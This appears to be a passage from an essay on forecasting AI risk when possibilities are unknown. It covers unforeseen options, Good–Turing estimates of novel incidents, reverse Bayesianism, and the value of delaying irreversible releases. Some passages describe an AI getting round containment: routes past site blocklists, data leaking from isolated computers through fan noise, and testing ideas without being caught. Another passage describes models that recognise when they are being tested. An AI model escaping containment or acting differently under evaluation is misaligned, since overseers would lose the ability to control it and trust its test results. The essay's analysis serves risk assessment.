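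The parts of economics that follow from logic or arithmetic are safer. The total that buyers pay must equal the total that sellers and tax collectors receive, whoever they are. The theorems of game theory are also safe, but a forecaster still has to check whether the agents meet the theorems' assumptions. Psychology remains useful for predicting how people who deal with an AI will behave, even if it reveals little about the AI.

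### Options that nobody has thought of

A superintelligence could surprise us without any new physics. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to use it. Mathematicians were right that trying every key would take too long, but Kocher's attack didn't require that.

Yudkowsky argues that options of this kind will usually make a smarter agent more capable than we expect, because it can look for the useful ones and ignore the rest. Suppose an AI has an untested idea that is equally likely to gain it 10 points or lose it 10. If it had to use the idea, it would gain nothing on average. If it can first test the idea at no cost and drop it if it is bad, it gains 5 points on average. If it has ten independent ideas like this, the chance that at least one is good is

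1 − (½)¹⁰ = 99.9%

The advantage is smaller if tests take a lot of resources or might give the agent away. Defenders can also look for unforeseen options, and may find something the AI did not expect.

This argument supports caution about any plan that depends on a complete list of what an AI could do. Suppose a company wants to keep an AI away from dangerous websites. If it blocks every site it knows to be dangerous, the AI can still use a new one. Allowing only three approved sites would block new ones too, but this plan still relies on the company knowing every way that information can leave the computer. Researchers have made even isolated computers leak data through the noise of their cooling fans.

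Yudkowsky therefore prefers policies that would still work if a superintelligence had options he had missed. He admits that the argument seems impossible to defeat, which is awkward because an argument that no evidence could defeat is not sensitive to the facts. If there were no important unknown options, he does not know how we could discover that. But he also says we should not be certain that a slightly superhuman AI would take over the universe in five seconds.

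### Whether a forecast needs safe exclusions

In July 1998, two months before the debate about Vinge's essay, members of the Extropians list argued about Dan Clemmensen's claim that nobody could assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence unless physics forbade it. If he was right, people would have no basis for steering events, an objection Bostrom later made to Vinge. Hanson (1998) replied that the claim seemed clearly false if taken literally. He asked whether his forecasts of 2098 would be no more accurate than those an ancestor might have made in 1898.

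Eugene Leitl thought that if a singularity came before 2098, a forecaster could safely rule out only violations of physical law, and that this would not rule out much (message quoted in Clemmensen, 1998).

Hanson answered that a forecaster only has to give a higher probability to what turns out to be the right answer, and does not need to safely rule anything out. He listed six questions about his ancestor's descendants in 2098, such as how many there would be and how long they would live. The table uses invented figures to show how two forecasters might answer the lifespan question.

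| Typical age at death in 2098 | Forecast made in 1898 | Forecast made in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 90% | 40% |
| 80 to 120 | 9% | 40% |
| Over 120 | 1% | 20% |

The later forecaster is less sure. But if people in 2098 typically live past 120, she will have assigned the right answer 20 times the probability her ancestor did. If they typically die before 80, she will have done worse than her ancestor. Hanson's point holds on average, for a rational forecaster who has more information.

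Leitl conceded this but replied, "much good this will do you". He joked that words such as "death" and "distance" might not mean anything by 2098. Clemmensen called Hanson's point "True, but not very helpful".

Hanson was right about forecasting, but a better forecast is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. A precaution that costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £50 million is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 2%. New information that raises the chance from 1% to 3% therefore changes the decision. Information that raises it from 10% to 30% doesn't, because the precaution was already worth taking at 10%.

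Leitl made a better objection a few days later, warning that it was dangerous to assume we could make useful forecasts over decades of rapid growth, because planners could then wrongly believe they could choose sensible strategies. This is a good reason to spread probabilities more widely, as the later forecaster in the table does, but not to stop assigning them. Hanson argued that knowledge improves gradually, so there is no point beyond which we know nothing, and pointed out that distant events are always harder to predict than near ones, with or without a singularity.

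Sullivan (1998) distinguished being wrong about what will happen from being unable to imagine the possibilities. Nobody in 1798 could predict how 1898 would turn out, but he thought people then could imagine many possibilities and might have come close to the truth without knowing it. Hanson's questions mostly avoid the problem of unimagined possibilities because their answers are numbers. The three rows in the table cover every possible age, so the right answer must be in one of them. A forecaster asked what will cause the next serious AI incident would need an extra row for causes nobody has thought of, and some way to choose its probability.

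### Estimating the chance of something new

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing and later wrote about an "intelligence explosion", helped to develop a method for choosing that number. Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents involving its AI systems and sorted them into kinds. Thirty of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

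incidents that are the only one of their kind ÷ all incidents = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

To see why, suppose we pick one of the 200 records at random and treat it as the newest. For 30 of the 200, none of the other 199 would be like it. If the next incident comes from the same source, it should be unlike any before it about as often.

The company can make this estimate without imagining any new kinds of incident. But the estimate doesn't measure how much harm a new kind would do, and it depends on how the company sorts its records. If the company treated leaks of addresses and phone numbers as the same kind, it would have fewer one-off incidents. With 12 instead of 30, the estimate would be 6%.

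The method fails when the system that produces the incidents changes. Suppose the AI has only answered questions until now, and the company lets it send emails and make payments. If 40% of incidents now involve these new powers, and none of those resembles anything in the records, the chance that the next incident is new becomes

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 100% = 49%

The company cannot get the 40% from its 200 records, because the AI could not send emails or make payments when the incidents happened.

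Repairs also change the system. If the company permanently fixed every kind of incident it had recorded, all later incidents would be of new kinds, but the total number would fall by about 85%. A rising share of new kinds can therefore be a sign of progress. *Predictions from Philosophy* (Bostrom, 1997) warns that naive uses of ordinary statistics in research on aliens gave results a false sense of rigour. The 15% estimate would also seem more rigorous than it is if the company used it for an AI with new abilities.

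A good theory can sometimes show when past records will stop being a reliable guide. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fermi's reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite with a rod that absorbed neutrons. The physicists pulled the rod out in stages, and each time the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Anyone who looked only at these readings would have expected the same thing to happen again.

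Fermi knew that the result depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If a source supplies neutrons at a steady rate, and *k* is below 1, the level settles at a value proportional to

1 / (1 − *k*)

This is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the level never settles. Before the final pull of the control rod, Fermi announced that the neutron count would keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until his team shut the reactor down. AI researchers have no equivalent of *k*.

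### How to revise beliefs when a new possibility appears

When somebody discovers a new possibility, she also has to decide what to do with her existing probabilities. In standard decision theory, an agent starts with a complete list of possibilities and rules some out as she learns more. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models an agent whose list grows as she becomes aware of new acts, new consequences, or new links between them.

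In their model, a state of the world specifies the consequence of each act. Suppose a developer can either release an AI system or hold it back, and either act could lead to a profit or a loss. There are then 2² = 4 possible states. If she realises that either act could also lead to a lawsuit, there are 3² = 9. If she instead thinks of a third act, such as releasing the system to a few customers, there are 2³ = 8.

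Karni and Vierø's rule is that the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities stay the same:

new P(*A*) / new P(*B*) = old P(*A*) / old P(*B*)

Suppose the developer thinks a release has an 80% chance of making a profit and a 20% chance of making a loss. She then thinks of the lawsuit and gives it a probability of 10%. The remaining 90% must be split between profit and loss in the same four-to-one ratio, so their chances become 72% and 18%. This rule reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which removes possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Karni and Vierø explain that the agent's attitude to risk also stays the same when possibilities are added.

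The rule does not determine the 10%, so the developer has to get it from somewhere else. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the model to discoveries that also rule out some old possibilities.

Philosophers including Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticised the rule, and some discoveries seem to change the old ratios. Suppose a developer thinks that a model which has passed its safety tests is nine times as likely to behave well in use as to behave badly. She then learns that models can recognise when they are being tested, a possibility she had never considered. This adds no third way for the model to behave, but it makes the test results weaker evidence than she thought, so the ratio should fall below nine to one. A missed consideration of this kind could, if strong enough, reverse her decision to release the model.

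In later work, Karni and Vierø let the agent suspect that she is unaware of something. She can then prepare for "none of the above", much as a household keeps savings for emergencies it cannot name. But to decide how much to prepare, she still has to judge how likely such an outcome is and how bad it would be.

### Whether unknown possibilities cancel out

If we know nothing about a missed consideration, it may seem as likely to favour an action as to count against it. We could then ignore unknown considerations, because on average they would cancel out. This is reasonable for many everyday choices, such as which shoe to put on first, where either choice might start a chain of events that ends in a disaster.

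Unknown possibilities may not cancel out for advanced AI, for two reasons. First, Yudkowsky argues that a smarter agent looks for the unknown options that help it. The options it finds therefore tend to make it more capable, which could be good or bad for people depending on what it is trying to do. Second, people can live only within a narrow range of conditions, so a large change that nobody chose for our benefit is more likely to harm us than to help, just as a random change to a working engine is more likely to break it than to improve it. This second reason is much weaker if the AI is trying to help us, or if people can reject changes they don't like.

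Even if unknown considerations do cancel out, they can be a reason to wait before doing something irreversible. Suppose that, on everything we know, releasing an AI system is worth 10 points. An unknown consideration is equally likely to add 100 points or subtract 100. If we release the system now and cannot withdraw it, the expected value is still 10. If waiting a year costs 5 points and reveals the consideration, we can release the system only if the news is good. The expected value of waiting is then

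½ × 110 + ½ × 0 − 5 = 50

Waiting is much better in this case, but to justify it we would need some reason to think that a year's delay would teach us something useful and that the release would be hard to reverse. If the delay taught us nothing, we would release the system anyway and lose 5 points. If we could withdraw the system without harm as soon as bad news arrived, releasing it now would be worth 55.

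Delay can also cause unknown harm. A less careful company might release its own system first, or people might die of a disease that the AI could have helped to cure.

The argument from missed considerations also applies to itself. In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that if scientists' past failures to conceive of better theories are a reason to doubt today's theories, then philosophers' past failures to think of objections are a reason to doubt today's philosophical positions, including Stanford's. Similarly, anyone who says we have probably missed a reason to fear AI has to accept that we may also have missed a reason not to fear it.

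Because we may have missed something, we have reason to be less confident in any long argument about AI, whether it ends in catastrophe or in safety. If an argument has five independent steps and we give each a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%, even before we allow for a step that nobody has thought of. But we can doubt the whole argument and still be confident in some of its parts. As Bostrom says of the search for aliens, we can sometimes answer part of a question with confidence even when we have little hope of answering the rest.
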